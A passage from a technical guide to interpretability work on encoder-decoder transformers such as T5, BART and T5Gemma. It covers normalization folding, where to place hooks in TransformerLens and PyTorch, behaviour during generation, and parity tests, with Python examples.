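Two normalizations have rescaled $f_1$ and one has rescaled $f_2$, with divisors that depend on the input, so this doesn't equal $x_0 + f_1 + f_2$. In a six-layer BART decoder, the output of the first self-attention layer goes through 18 normalizations before it reaches the output layer. If we ignore the learned weights and assume each new output is uncorrelated with the stream and has half its variance, each normalization shrinks everything already in the stream to about 82% of its size. After all 18, only 2.6% of the first self-attention layer's direct contribution remains.

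Adding up raw component outputs therefore gives the wrong total in BART and greatly exaggerates the direct effect of early layers. A researcher can get an exact sum for a single run by saving the divisors and treating them as constants. Each normalization then becomes a linear step plus a bias, and the sum must include the biases as separate terms. This sum describes how the model reached its output in that run, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing a component, because removing it would change the divisors. T5 has the same problem with contributions to the logits, but only at the final normalization.

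BART's remaining differences are simpler:

- Its attention scores include the usual division by the square root of the head width, and its linear layers have biases.
- The output layer adds a fixed bias to each token's logit. This shifts a logit difference by the same amount in the clean and corrupted runs, so it cancels when a researcher compares them.
- The decoder starts with token 2 by default, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. This is BART's end-of-sequence token. BART's tokenizer also puts a beginning-of-sequence token in front of the target, so row 0 normally predicts that token and row 1 predicts the first word.

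Models with the same layout can differ in these details. According to the commit message on GitCode, MarianMT has no normalization after the embeddings, uses sinusoidal position embeddings, and multiplies its token embeddings by $\sqrt{d}$. Its output bias has trained values, so a port can't leave it out.

### Which kinds of normalization folding still work

Normalization folding moves a normalization layer's learned weights into the matrices that read its output. For RMS normalization with weights $w$, and $\hat{x}$ for the vector after rescaling but before the weights,

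$$W(w \odot \hat{x}) = \big(W\,\text{diag}(w)\big)\,\hat{x}$$

Folding the normalization weights $w$ into the next matrix $W$, by replacing $W$ with $W\,\text{diag}(w)$ and setting $w$ to ones, doesn't change the function the model computes. The matrices are then easier to compare because they show the full effect of a direction in the stream, except for the division by the vector's size, which remains because it isn't linear. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* offers folding and several related simplifications, but it allows folding for RMS normalization only if the user turns off bias folding and weight centering.

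In T5, the normalization weights before self-attention fold into the query, key and value matrices, and those before the MLP fold into its input matrix, or into both input matrices in a gated MLP. In cross-attention, only the queries come from the decoder, so the decoder's normalization weights fold into $W_Q$ alone. Code written for GPT-2 that folds them into all three matrices would corrupt the keys and values.

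The cross-attention keys and values are computed from the encoder output, so the weights of the encoder's final normalization fold into $W_K$ and $W_V$. All decoder layers share that output, so the weights have to be folded in at all six layers of T5-small, which means 96 matrices if each head has its own. Missing one layer would change the model. Folding also changes the encoder output that a hook records, so a researcher has to divide out the normalization weights before patching an encoder output saved from the original model into the folded one.

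The decoder's final normalization should fold into the output layer, but in the original T5 that layer shares its matrix $E$ with the input embedding, so changing $E$ would change what both stacks receive. The solution is to copy the output matrix first, then fold both $w$ and the factor $d^{-1/2}$ into the copy. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package* describes how `TransformerBridge` already does something similar for Cohere's decoder-only models, copying the output matrix before multiplying it by a scaling factor so that the input embedding keeps its original values. PaddleNLP's code decides whether to apply $d^{-1/2}$ by checking whether the embeddings are tied, so a port based on it has to apply the factor exactly once.

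Most of BART's normalization layers can't be folded into the next sublayer, because their output also goes along the skip connection to the next addition. Moving $\gamma$ into the next sublayer's matrices would leave the skip connection without it. The exceptions are the last normalization in the encoder, which feeds only cross-attention, and the last one in the decoder, which feeds only the output layer. Both can be folded, including their biases.

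Weight centering gives the opposite result. In GPT-2, every component that reads the residual stream does so through LayerNorm, which removes the mean. GitHub's *further comments* on TransformerLens therefore concludes that the matrices writing to the stream can have their means removed too. In T5, this would change the model, as the example with (1, 3) shows. In BART, it works for the attention and MLP output matrices because LayerNorm immediately follows each addition. It also works for the embeddings, but only if the output layer has its own copy of them.

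| Step | Original T5 | BART |
|---|---|---|
| Fold normalization into the next sublayer | Valid | Blocked by the skip connection |
| Fold the encoder's last normalization into cross-attention keys and values | Valid | Valid |
| Fold the decoder's last normalization into the output layer | Valid after copying the output matrix | Valid after copying the output matrix |
| Center the attention and MLP output weights | Changes the model | Valid |
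| Center the output matrix across the vocabulary | Valid for probabilities, after copying | Valid for probabilities, after copying |
| Fold value biases into the output bias | No biases to fold | Valid |

Centering the output matrix subtracts the same amount from every logit. This doesn't change the probabilities, but it does change the logits, so individual logits can't be compared between centered and uncentered models. Value-bias folding relies on attention weights adding up to one, as they also do in cross-attention. It stops being exact if an experiment sets some weights to zero without rescaling the others.

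### T5Gemma and T5Gemma 2

Despite its name, T5Gemma has few of T5's numerical details, because its layers come from Gemma 2. Hugging Face lists these differences that affect a port:

- Rotary position embeddings replace the bias table. They rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so there is no separate bias to record or remove.
- In the default configuration, eight query heads share four sets of keys and values. Patching one key or value therefore affects two heads.
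- The model does scale its attention scores, and then limits them with $50\tanh(s/50)$. It limits the logits in the same way, with 30 in place of 50.
- Some layers attend only within a sliding window, 4,096 tokens by default.

The tanh that caps the logits makes them a nonlinear function of the final vector, so a contribution analysis should use the values from before the tanh. The output matrix also can't be centered, because subtracting a constant before the tanh changes the differences between logits and therefore the probabilities.

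T5Gemma still has a separate cross-attention layer in every decoder block, so T5's cross-attention hooks have equivalents there. Its encoder and decoder have separate input embeddings, whereas T5Gemma 2, like T5, uses one matrix for both inputs and the output. Zhang and colleagues found that sharing the embeddings cut a test model's parameters by 10.5% with almost no loss in quality.

T5Gemma 2's decoder uses merged attention instead. With the notation from the cross-attention equation, and ignoring the normalization after the layer, one head returns

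$$\text{out}_t = W_O W_V \left(\sum_{i \leq t} a(t,i)\,x_i + \sum_{j=1}^{n} a(t,j)\,e_j\right)$$

where one softmax produces all the weights. Even without a cross-attention module to hook, a researcher can separate the two sums by splitting the attention pattern. Zhang and colleagues put the target positions first, so the last ten columns of the example's 5 × 15 pattern belong to the source.

The two parts are not independent, however. If a patch raises the score of a target token, every source token loses weight. Removing the source sum after the softmax also differs from masking the source beforehand, because masking shifts the source's weight to the target positions. Hugging Face's implementation has a cross-attention cache for generation, as a commit message on SemanticDiff mentions, but this doesn't mean the model has a separate cross-attention layer.

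Merging also prevents the folding step that works for T5's encoder output. The decoder vectors and the encoder output are normalized with separate learned weights but share $W_K$ and $W_V$, so folding either set of weights into these matrices would also apply it to the other set of vectors. T5Gemma 2 also normalizes the queries and keys, so even the unmasked scores aren't a product of two vectors and a fixed matrix.

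The paper's attention equation also needs care in a port, because it multiplies the scores by the mask. If the mask consists of zeros and ones, a hidden position gets a score of zero, which still receives weight in a softmax. A working implementation has to add a large negative number to that position's score instead.

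## Putting hooks on an encoder-decoder model

To add hooks to an encoder-decoder model, a researcher can rewrite the model with hook points built in, wrap Hugging Face's version in an adapter, or attach PyTorch hooks directly to Hugging Face's modules. For T5, BART and most translation models, an adapter is the best place to start because TransformerLens already has one and it runs Hugging Face's original computations.

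| Route | Example | When to choose it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | `HookedEncoderDecoder` | To reproduce results from the older class, or to study a small model whose code the researcher controls | Any numerical detail can be wrong |
| Adapter | `TransformerBridge` | The model has an adapter and the experiment needs many hooks | Many analysis functions still expect a decoder-only model |
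| Direct hooks | PyTorch, nnsight, pyvene | The model has no adapter, or the experiment needs only a few hooks | Module names and return values differ between models |

### The hooks in a T5 decoder block

Hugging Face stores T5's decoder blocks in a list called `decoder.block`. Each block has its own list, `layer`, with one entry each for self-attention, cross-attention and the MLP, in that order. Every entry normalizes its input, runs the sublayer and adds the result to the residual stream. The output of `layer[1]` is therefore the stream after cross-attention, while the output of `layer[1].EncDecAttention` is only what cross-attention added. Both are 5 × 512 in the translation example, so mixing them up raises no error.

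The table covers the fourth decoder block of T5-small. In the second column, `b` stands for `model.decoder.block[3]` and `c` for `b.layer[1].EncDecAttention`. The bridge's hook names all start with `decoder_blocks.3.`, and the shapes leave out the batch dimension.

| Activation | Hugging Face module | Bridge hook | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream before the block | input of `b` | `hook_in` | 5 × 512 |
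| Residual stream after self-attention | output of `b.layer[0]` | `ln2.hook_in`, for reading only | 5 × 512 |
| Cross-attention queries | output of `c.q` | `cross_attn.q.hook_out` | 5 × 8 × 64 |
| Cross-attention keys | output of `c.k` | `cross_attn.k.hook_out` | 10 × 8 × 64 |
| Cross-attention values | output of `c.v` | `cross_attn.v.hook_out` | 10 × 8 × 64 |
| Cross-attention pattern | no module of its own | calculated from queries and keys | 8 × 5 × 10 |
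| Weighted average of the values | input of `c.o` | `cross_attn.o.hook_in` | 5 × 8 × 64 |
| Cross-attention output | output of `c` | `cross_attn.hook_out` | 5 × 512 |
| Residual stream after cross-attention | output of `b.layer[1]` | `ln3.hook_in`, for reading only | 5 × 512 |
| Residual stream after the MLP | output of `b` | `hook_out` | 5 × 512 |

A direct PyTorch hook returns the queries as a 5 × 512 array with the eight heads side by side. The bridge splits the last dimension into heads, as TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package* describes. In T5-small, the unsplit queries have the same shape as the residual stream, so these two are also easy to confuse.

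TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.t5_block module* lists short names for the residual stream before and after a T5 block, but none for the two points inside the block. A researcher can read the stream at each of these points from the input to the next normalization layer. Replacing that input doesn't replace the stream, because T5's skip connection goes around the normalization. For example, a patch at `ln2.hook_in` changes the cross-attention queries but not the stream carried by the skip connection.

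To change the stream after self-attention, a researcher can use a PyTorch hook to replace the output of `layer[0]`. In the bridge, a hook on `self_attn.hook_out` can make the same edit. If $x$ is the stream before the block and $y$ is the desired value after self-attention, the bridge hook returns $y - x$, and the block then adds $x$ to get $y$.

The model has one hook for the encoder output, `encoder_ln_final.hook_out`, with shape 10 × 512. An edit there reaches cross-attention in all six decoder layers. To change what a single layer receives from the source, the researcher edits that layer's cross-attention keys and values.

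The cross-attention pattern has no module because Hugging Face computes the softmax with a function call inside the attention layer. It is easy to calculate from the queries and keys:

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoTokenizer
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

name = "google-t5/t5-small"
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(name, device="cpu")
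tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)

source = tok("translate English to German: That is good.",
             return_tensors="pt").input_ids
target = tok("Das ist gut.", return_tensors="pt").input_ids
start = torch.tensor([[0]])                    # T5's padding token
decoder_input = torch.cat([start, target[:, :-1]], dim=1)

layer = "decoder_blocks.3.cross_attn"
names = [f"{layer}.{x}.hook_out" for x in ("q", "k", "v")]
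assert all(n in bridge.hook_dict for n in names)

with torch.no_grad():
    logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(
        source, decoder_input=decoder_input, names_filter=names)

q, k, v = (cache[n] for n in names)            # batch, position, head, 64
scores = torch.einsum("bthd,bshd->bhts", q, k)
pattern = scores.softmax(dim=-1)               # batch, head, target, source
```

This works because T5's cross-attention doesn't scale its scores or add a position bias. For BART, the scores must first be divided by the square root of the head width. In a padded batch, the padding positions need a large negative score before the softmax. With `output_attentions=True`, Hugging Face's own model returns the same array as `cross_attentions[3]`, which can be used to check the result.

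The `assert` line matters because the bridge ignores hook names that don't exist. `bridge.hook_dict` contains every valid name. The method `block_hooks(3)` returns an empty list for T5 because it searches for names that start with `blocks.3.`.

Editing the pattern takes one more step. The bridge's basic attention component passes the calculation to Hugging Face and puts hooks on the layer's input and output, so a pattern that comes back with the output arrives too late to edit. But the pattern affects the model only through the weighted average of the values. A researcher can calculate that average from a new pattern and insert it:

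```python
def use_new_pattern(z, hook):
    return torch.einsum("bhts,bshd->bthd", new_pattern, v)

bridge.run_with_hooks(source, decoder_input=decoder_input,
    fwd_hooks=[(f"{layer}.o.hook_in", use_new_pattern)])
```

The result is exact as long as `v` matches the values in the current run, so the need to edit attention patterns doesn't justify rewriting a model.

### The older class, `HookedEncoderDecoder`

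TransformerLens added T5 support in version 2.1.0, according to the changelog on Safety CLI. `HookedEncoderDecoder` reimplements the whole model and names its hooks after the two stacks, as in `decoder.3.cross_attn.hook_pattern`. This hook is between the softmax and the weighted average, so a researcher can edit the attention pattern directly.

The class has several limits besides its experimental status, as its June 2024 source code in TransformerLens shows:

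- It does no weight preprocessing. For T5 this is mostly an advantage, because the hooks then record the same vectors as the original model, and weight centering would change T5's output anyway.
- It runs on one device and raises an error if the configuration asks for more. T5-11B needs about 44 GB for its weights alone in 32-bit precision, so it won't fit on many GPUs.
- `hook_embed` records the source embeddings but not the target embeddings. The target embeddings are still available as the residual stream before decoder block 0.
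- It leaves out dropout, which makes no difference to a trained model in evaluation mode but rules out reproducing a training run.
- The forward function gives the decoder blocks a padding mask for the source but no mask for the target. Any causal masking has to happen inside the attention layer.

An easy test of the last point is to change the final token of the decoder input, which should leave the logits at all earlier target positions unchanged.

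As of TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/ 90%* (2025), the code for T5's attention creates a hook point for the position bias, `rel_pos_hook`, but never passes the bias through it. The main forward function also passes the bias directly to the blocks, so a function attached to this hook probably never runs.

The other problem is that this code also applies the encoder's bucket rule in the decoder. The encoder and decoder rules agree for earlier tokens up to eight places away and first differ at nine. Decoder inputs of up to nine tokens therefore get the correct bias, so "Das ist gut." would not reveal the bug. A test of this class needs a decoder input of at least ten tokens, and preferably several dozen.

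TransformerLens' *Model Tables* lists `HookedTransformer` as deprecated since version 3.0, with removal planned for the next major version. The notice doesn't mention `HookedEncoderDecoder`, but that class reuses `HookedTransformer`'s configuration and many of its components, so new projects have little reason to depend on it.

### `TransformerBridge` and the T5 adapter

The bridge replaced rewritten models because keeping each rewrite faithful to the original took too much work. According to TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification*, an adapter consists of configuration settings, a map from standard component names to Hugging Face's modules, and rules for reshaping weights. The T5 adapter maps the shared embeddings, both stacks and the output layer. It handles both the original T5's MLP and Flan-T5's gated MLP.

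In such a map, the entry for T5's cross-attention would look something like this:

```python
"cross_attn": AttentionBridge(
    name="layer.1.EncDecAttention",
    config=self.cfg,
    is_cross_attention=True,
    submodules={x: LinearBridge(name=x) for x in ("q", "k", "v", "o")},
)
```

The flag `is_cross_attention` makes the component supply `key_value_states`, the argument through which cross-attention receives the encoder's vectors. Hugging Face's code already passes this argument in a normal run, so the flag mainly matters when TransformerLens tests a layer by itself on random inputs. A related flag supplies a position bias of zeros for T5's attention. Neither flag adds cross-attention to the model-wide weight properties.

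Someone writing an adapter for another encoder-decoder model should start from an existing one for T5 or BART, because the specification's templates are for decoder-only models. Their block list is "always named" `blocks`, and their weight rules are for `blocks.{i}.attn`. The writer also has to add the model class to TransformerLens's list of sequence-to-sequence architectures, which the loader uses to choose the Hugging Face class. Loading BART with the class for causal language models would leave out the encoder, and the decoder would skip its cross-attention layers unless the caller supplied encoder vectors.

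The bridge's default hook names follow the adapter's component names, as in `cross_attn.q.hook_out`. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* explains that `enable_compatibility_mode()` adds older names such as `hook_q`. By default, this call also processes the weights, so a researcher who wants only the older names for T5 should use `enable_compatibility_mode(no_processing=True)`.

The processing code in TransformerLens doesn't fully cover encoder-decoder models. For example, a function that builds separate weight arrays for each head stops immediately if the model has no list called `blocks`. The T5 and BART adapters turn off normalization folding, and the developers skip the compatibility-mode tests for both families, according to commit messages on GitCode. Weight centering is a separate setting that is on by default, so turning off folding doesn't fully protect T5.

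`tokens_to_residual_directions` gives misleading results when the normalization weights are left unfolded, because it returns a token's column of the output matrix as the token's direction in the residual stream. For the original T5, the researcher has to multiply that column entry by entry by the weights of the decoder's final normalization, and then by $d^{-1/2}$ if the size of the direction matters.

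By default, the bridge adds a beginning-of-sequence token to text input, even for models trained without one. It also removes the end token if the configuration records that the tokenizer adds one. T5's encoder expects an end token and no beginning token. If both defaults applied to the translation example, the source would still have ten tokens, but every word would be one position later than it should be.

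Setting `prepend_bos=False` doesn't help in `run_with_cache`, because the function converts text to tokens before it uses that setting. The code above avoids both problems by passing token IDs from Hugging Face's tokenizer.

**Argument order.** `HookedEncoderDecoder` takes the decoder tokens as its second argument, so older scripts may contain `run_with_cache(source, decoder_input)`. In the bridge, the second argument of `run_with_cache` is `return_cache_object`. A decoder input with several tokens causes an error because PyTorch can't convert it to true or false. But T5's start token has ID 0, so a decoder input with only that token counts as `False`. The bridge then runs the decoder on the source text and returns a plain dictionary without raising an error. Passing the decoder tokens as `decoder_input=` works in both versions.

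The bridge has a clear advantage for large models because it can split them across several GPUs. It also makes Hugging Face use its "eager" attention code, which exposes the attention scores and patterns. The faster default code can give outputs that differ from the eager code's by about 0.001 in 32-bit precision, so a comparison between the bridge and Hugging Face should use eager attention for both.

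### Getting the missing cross-attention weights

In the older `HookedEncoderDecoder` class, the stacked `W_Q`, `W_K`, `W_V` and `W_O` matrices leave out cross-attention, and so do the `QK` and `OV` properties built from them. The bridge's versions of the stacked matrices raise an error for T5.

Each cross-attention layer does have its own weight properties, so a researcher can build the missing arrays in a few lines:

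```python
def stack(name):
    return torch.stack([getattr(b.cross_attn, name)
                        for b in bridge.decoder_blocks])

W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_O = map(stack, ("W_Q", "W_K", "W_V", "W_O"))
QK = W_Q @ W_K.transpose(-2, -1)      # 6, 8, 512, 512
OV = W_V @ W_O                        # 6, 8, 512, 512
```

The older class uses `model.decoder` instead of `bridge.decoder_blocks`. For T5-11B, which has 24 layers of 128 heads, each product would contain about 3.2 billion numbers, so it is better to keep the factors separate.

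Both dimensions of `QK` and `OV` are 512, but they refer to different vectors. In `QK`, rows correspond to the decoder's normalized residual stream and columns to the encoder output. In `OV`, rows correspond to the encoder output and columns to the decoder's residual stream. Some common GPT-2 analyses are therefore not meaningful here. For example, positive eigenvalues of an `OV` matrix are commonly taken as a sign that a head copies tokens. Interpreting eigenvalues this way requires the matrix's input and output to share a space, but here the input comes from the encoder and the output goes to the decoder.

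The head labels also need to be extended to cross-attention. `HookedEncoderDecoder` only labels encoder heads (`EL0H0`) and decoder self-attention heads (`DL0H0`). A third prefix, such as the `X` in `XL0H0`, keeps two heads with the same layer and head number from sharing a label.

### Direct hooks, nnsight and pyvene

A direct hook needs no adapter and reaches the residual stream inside the block, where the bridge's documented hooks only allow reading. This code saves the stream after cross-attention in every decoder layer, with `model` as an ordinary Hugging Face T5:

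```python
cache, handles = {}, []

for i, block in enumerate(model.decoder.block):
    def save(module, args, output, i=i):
        cache[i] = output[0].detach().clone()
    handles.append(block.layer[1].register_forward_hook(save))

with torch.no_grad():
    model(input_ids=source, decoder_input_ids=decoder_input)

for handle in handles:
    handle.remove()
```

The `i=i` gives each function its own layer number. Without it, every hook would use the final value of `i`, and the cache would have only one entry.

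The entries in a block's `layer` return different types of output. The self-attention and cross-attention entries return a tuple whose first element is the residual stream, so an edit has to return the new stream together with the rest of the tuple. The MLP entry returns only the array, so `output[0]` would select the first sentence of the batch. Encoder blocks have no cross-attention, so their `layer[1]` is the MLP, and reusing the decoder's `layer[1]` code there causes this error.

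Cross-attention receives the encoder's vectors through the keyword argument `key_value_states`. By default, a PyTorch pre-hook, which runs before a module, receives only positional arguments, so it can read or replace `key_value_states` only if it is registered with `with_kwargs=True`.

Saved activations should be cloned, because `detach()` alone returns a tensor that shares memory with the original. If the model later changes that memory, the saved values change too. For example, LED, a version of BART for long documents, divides its encoder queries in place, according to GitCode.

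If the encoder and decoder share an embedding layer, a hook on it runs twice per forward pass, first for the source and then for the target. A cache with one entry per name keeps only the target embeddings, because the second call overwrites the first. Saving the inputs to the first encoder block and the first decoder block avoids this.

nnsight and pyvene are general libraries for intervening on PyTorch models. With nnsight, the researcher writes reads and edits inside a `trace` block, using the model's own module names, and the library manages the hooks. Recent versions can also reach operations inside a module's forward function, including the softmax that produces the attention pattern. The library's class for language models loads causal models by default, so the simplest way to use T5 is to load it with Hugging Face and pass it to the general `NNsight` class.

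In pyvene, the researcher describes each intervention in a configuration that gives the component and the type of change. pyvene works well for interventions with trainable parameters, such as searching for the directions in an activation that represent a particular variable. With both libraries, the researcher has to know whether an index refers to a source or a target position. The Hugging Face column of the hook table applies to both.

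### Encoder-decoder models added in 2026

In spring 2026, TransformerLens had an adapter for T5 but none for BART. By July, according to GitCode, it had adapters for BART, MarianMT, mBART, Pegasus, M2M100, Blenderbot, LongT5, LED and Florence-2. The code also includes one for T5Gemma. The M2M100 adapter covers the NLLB-200 translation models. Another change lets the T5 adapter load the 3B and 11B checkpoints, which use an older class name. Claude Fable 5 is listed as a co-author in the commit messages for most of the new adapters.

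One shared class now handles BART, MarianMT, mBART, Pegasus, Blenderbot and M2M100, whose block structures are the same apart from a few settings. Their hooks can still record different things:

| Model | Effect on hooks |
|---|---|
| MarianMT, Pegasus, Blenderbot | The embedding hook records token vectors before the model multiplies them by $\sqrt{d}$ |
| M2M100, NLLB-200, mBART | The embedding hook records token vectors after any such multiplication |
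| LongT5 | The encoder attends within blocks of text, so its position bias has a different shape |
| LED | The encoder pads its input to a full window, so a ten-token source gives activations at 1,024 positions |
| Florence-2 | The image encoder is a single component with no hooks inside |

For a vector width of 1,024, the embedding scale is 32, so adding the same steering vector at the embedding hook could have 32 times as much effect in Pegasus as in M2M100. In LED, an average over all encoder positions would be almost entirely padding. In M2M100 and NLLB-200, a target-language token comes before the first word, so row 0 of the logits predicts the language and row 1 the first word.

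In July 2026, the library's registry listed 15,585 supported models, and the developers had verified 1,109 of them. Support usually means that an adapter exists for the model's class, so a particular checkpoint still needs a parity test.

Blenderbot was the first model in the bridge with stacks of unequal depth. Its 400M version has two encoder layers and twelve decoder layers. `cfg.n_layers` gives the decoder's depth, so looping over the encoder with `range(cfg.n_layers)` includes ten layers that don't exist. Indexing `encoder_blocks` raises an error at the third layer, but `run_with_hooks` silently skips the missing hook names, so a plot of the results would show ten nonexistent encoder layers as having no effect. Taking each stack's depth from `len(bridge.encoder_blocks)` and `len(bridge.decoder_blocks)` prevents this.

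The Blenderbot adapter still requires both stacks to have the same number of heads and the same MLP width. In the T5Gemma model with a 9B encoder and a 2B decoder, the stacks differ in vector width as well as depth, so a single `d_model` can't describe both. The model's cross-attention computes keys and values from the encoder's wider vectors and queries from the decoder's narrower ones. Code for such models should get sizes from the weights of the layer it is using.

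### Hooks during generation

The number of times a hook runs during generation depends on the library. For an encoder-decoder model, the bridge's `generate` reruns both stacks for every new token, so encoder hooks run once per output token and decoder hooks receive all the target positions so far. An intervention that adds random noise to the encoder would use new noise for every output token unless the researcher fixes the noise in advance.

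Hugging Face's `generate` runs the encoder once and, by default, reuses the decoder's earlier keys and values. After the first step, decoder hooks receive only the newest position, so an index such as `[:, 3]` fails. Hooks on the cross-attention keys and values run only at the first step, because the source doesn't change. Setting `use_cache=False` makes the decoder process the whole target so far at each step.

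The cross-attention patterns also come in pieces. A user who posted *Google T5 cross_attentions output* on Hugging Face's forum found one set for each generated token, with six arrays of shape batch × 8 × 1 × source length. The user took the six for the number of heads and couldn't explain the eight. T5-small has six layers and eight heads. With greedy decoding, this puts one layer's pattern back together:

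```python
pattern = torch.cat([step[3] for step in out.cross_attentions], dim=2)
```

Beam search keeps several candidate translations and can switch between them, so the rows may come from different candidates.

By default, the `generate` functions in both TransformerLens classes sample randomly and stop after ten new tokens. Setting `do_sample=False` makes the output repeatable. For most experiments, it is simpler to generate the translation once and then use it as a fixed decoder input. Every hook then runs in a single pass, with all source and target positions present.

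If an experiment changes only the decoder, the researcher can compute the encoder output once and pass it to each run as `encoder_outputs`. The bridge forwards this argument to Hugging Face. The encoder then doesn't run, so any hooks on it have no effect and raise no error.

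## Checking that the hooked model still computes the same thing

A parity test checks that a hooked model gives the same outputs as the original implementation. For T5, testing one sentence isn't enough, because an error in the position bias, a mask or the generation cache may not affect short or unpadded inputs. A full set of tests on T5-small can run on a laptop, so the tests are worth repeating after every upgrade of TransformerLens or Hugging Face's library.

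### The test sequence

The code below tests the bridge against a separate copy of T5-small. The copy has to be separate because the bridge inserts its own components into the model it wraps.

```python
import torch
from transformers import T5ForConditionalGeneration
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

name = "google-t5/t5-small"
hf = T5ForConditionalGeneration.from_pretrained(
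    name, dtype=torch.float32, attn_implementation="eager").eval()
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(name, device="cpu").eval()

def original(src, mask, dec):
    return hf(input_ids=src, attention_mask=mask,
              decoder_input_ids=dec).logits

def port(src, mask, dec):
    return bridge(src, attention_mask=mask, decoder_input=dec)

def gap(a, b):                       # largest difference in each row
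    return (a - b).abs().amax(dim=(0, 2))

n = 150                              # then repeat with n = 5
src = torch.randint(3, 32000, (1, n))
dec = torch.randint(3, 32000, (1, n))
dec[:, 0] = 0                        # start token
mask = torch.ones_like(src)
pad = torch.zeros(1, 7, dtype=torch.long)

with torch.no_grad():
    base = port(src, mask, dec)
    repeat = gap(base, port(src, mask, dec))
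    parity = gap(base, original(src, mask, dec))

    changed = dec.clone()
    changed[:, n // 2] += 1
    causal = gap(base, port(src, mask, changed))

    padded = gap(base, port(torch.cat([src, pad], 1),
                            torch.cat([mask, pad], 1), dec))
```

The texts can be random tokens, because the model computes logits for any target prefix. Random tokens also make it easy to choose the length. With 150 tokens, both stacks reach their last position bucket. T5's padding token has ID 0, so `pad` can extend both the source and its mask with zeros. To test the older class, `port` should return `model(src, dec, one_zero_attention_mask=mask)`.

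| Test | Correct result | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Run the port twice | No difference | Small random differences in every row: dropout is on |
| Load the original twice | No difference | Unrelated logits: the checkpoint lacks some weights |
| Compare with the original, 5 target tokens | Zero or rounding error | Every row is wrong: scaling, normalization or a mask |
| Compare with the original, 150 target tokens | Zero or rounding error | Early rows match and later ones don't: position bias |
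| Change one target token | Only that row and later rows change | Earlier rows change: the causal mask is missing or wrong |
| Pad the source | Zero or rounding error | Every row changes: some layer attends to the padding |
| Add an empty hook | Exactly zero | The hook alters the activation, or an old hook is still attached |
| Compare cached with uncached generation | Zero or rounding error | The first token matches and later ones don't: wrong positions in the cache |

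The `gap` function returns one number per target position because the pattern of errors helps to find the cause. If every logit is 22.6 times too large, for instance, the port is missing T5-small's output factor. When the cause isn't obvious, the researcher can first compare the encoder output with the original model's. If they differ, the error is in the encoder. If they match, the researcher can compare the decoder's residual stream layer by layer to find the first difference.

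A hook point in TransformerLens is an identity module, which passes its input through unchanged, as TransformerLens explains. Adding a hook that does nothing should therefore leave every logit exactly the same. A stricter version returns a copy of the activation, which also tests the code that writes values back:

```python
names = ["encoder_ln_final.hook_out",
         "decoder_blocks.3.cross_attn.q.hook_out"]
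seen = []

def copy(x, hook):
    seen.append(hook.name)
    return x.clone()

with torch.no_grad():
    hooked = bridge.run_with_hooks(
        src, attention_mask=mask, decoder_input=dec,
        fwd_hooks=[(h, copy) for h in names])

assert torch.equal(hooked, base)
assert set(seen) == set(names)
```

The last line is necessary because a misspelled hook name also leaves the logits unchanged. A hook that runs might still receive an activation that the model never uses again. Replacing `x.clone()` with `torch.zeros_like(x)` should change the logits, and if it doesn't, patching there will have no effect either. A final run without hooks should reproduce `base`. TransformerLens removes hooks at the end of a `with model.hooks(...)` block, but PyTorch hooks stay until the researcher removes them.

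All these tests compare against Hugging Face's model, so they can't detect a bug in it, such as the wrong output scaling in T5 v1.1. The loss on a real sentence and its translation gives an independent check. Logits that are far too small make the predictions nearly uniform, which pushes the loss towards $\ln 32{,}128$, or about 10.4.

### How much numerical difference to expect

An adapter should match the original model almost exactly when both use the same attention code in 32-bit precision. TransformerLens's developers measured a difference of zero for the M2M100, mBART and Pegasus adapters, and about 0.00002 for Blenderbot. A rewritten model may add the same numbers in a different order, so a small difference from the original is normal.

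According to TransformerLens, eager attention and Hugging Face's faster default differ by about 0.001 because they perform operations in a different order. A tolerance set slightly above 0.001 to allow for this could miss real bugs, which can cause errors just as small. When the developers deliberately disabled one normalization step in FalconMamba, a model without attention, the error rose from about 0.0000002 to just over 0.001. A wrong rotation in the attention code for GLM-4.7-Flash changed the attention output by about 0.005. Using eager attention in both the hooked and original models allows a much stricter tolerance, such as 0.0001.

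Low precision also hides errors. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a logit of 20 can't change by less than that. It is better to test in 32-bit precision and switch to 16 bits afterwards.

### Testing the masks

In the causal test, changing a token must change its own row. If no row changes, the decoder probably never received the new input. If earlier rows change, the number of changed rows helps identify the masking error. Every earlier row can change if the causal mask is missing. If the mask instead lets each position see one token too many, information moves back one position per layer, so only the six rows before the changed token can change in T5-small's six-layer decoder.

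A developer who ports T5 by copying Hugging Face's model file can lose the decoder's causal mask, because older versions of the library created it in a shared function, `get_extended_attention_mask`, in another file. The opposite mistake is to apply a causal mask in the encoder. A researcher can check for this by changing the last source token and confirming that the encoder output for the first token changes.

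According to Hugging Face, T5's encoder accepts padding on the left or the right because its positions are relative, so the source padding test works with either. Left padding shifts all the source tokens equally, so the distances between them stay the same, and cross-attention has no position bias for the shift to affect. In BART, left padding changes each token's position vector, so the logits can change even when the port is correct.

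If padding the source changes T5's logits, the researcher can compare the encoder output with and without padding to find the cause. If the real tokens' vectors change, the encoder's self-attention isn't masking the padding. If they stay the same, the cause is probably cross-attention. According to TransformerLens, `HookedEncoderDecoder` infers the mask only from text input, so the researcher has to supply it when passing token IDs. Otherwise, the model attends to every token, including the padding.

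The vectors at padding positions don't need to match. If a mask hides every key from a position, TransformerLens's attention code sets that position's attention weights to zero, while other implementations may spread the weight over the hidden tokens. Neither choice affects the real tokens as long as the mask keeps them from attending to padding.

Target padding needs separate treatment. The forum post *Is T5 expected to ignore padding tokens in `decoder_input_ids`* reports that T5 attends to padding in the decoder unless the caller supplies `decoder_attention_mask`. If the padding is on the right, the causal mask hides it from the real tokens, so only the rows for the padding can change. If it is on the left, the real tokens can attend to it, so the caller has to supply a mask that hides the padding but not the start token.

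### A worked example: the decoder's position bias in the older class

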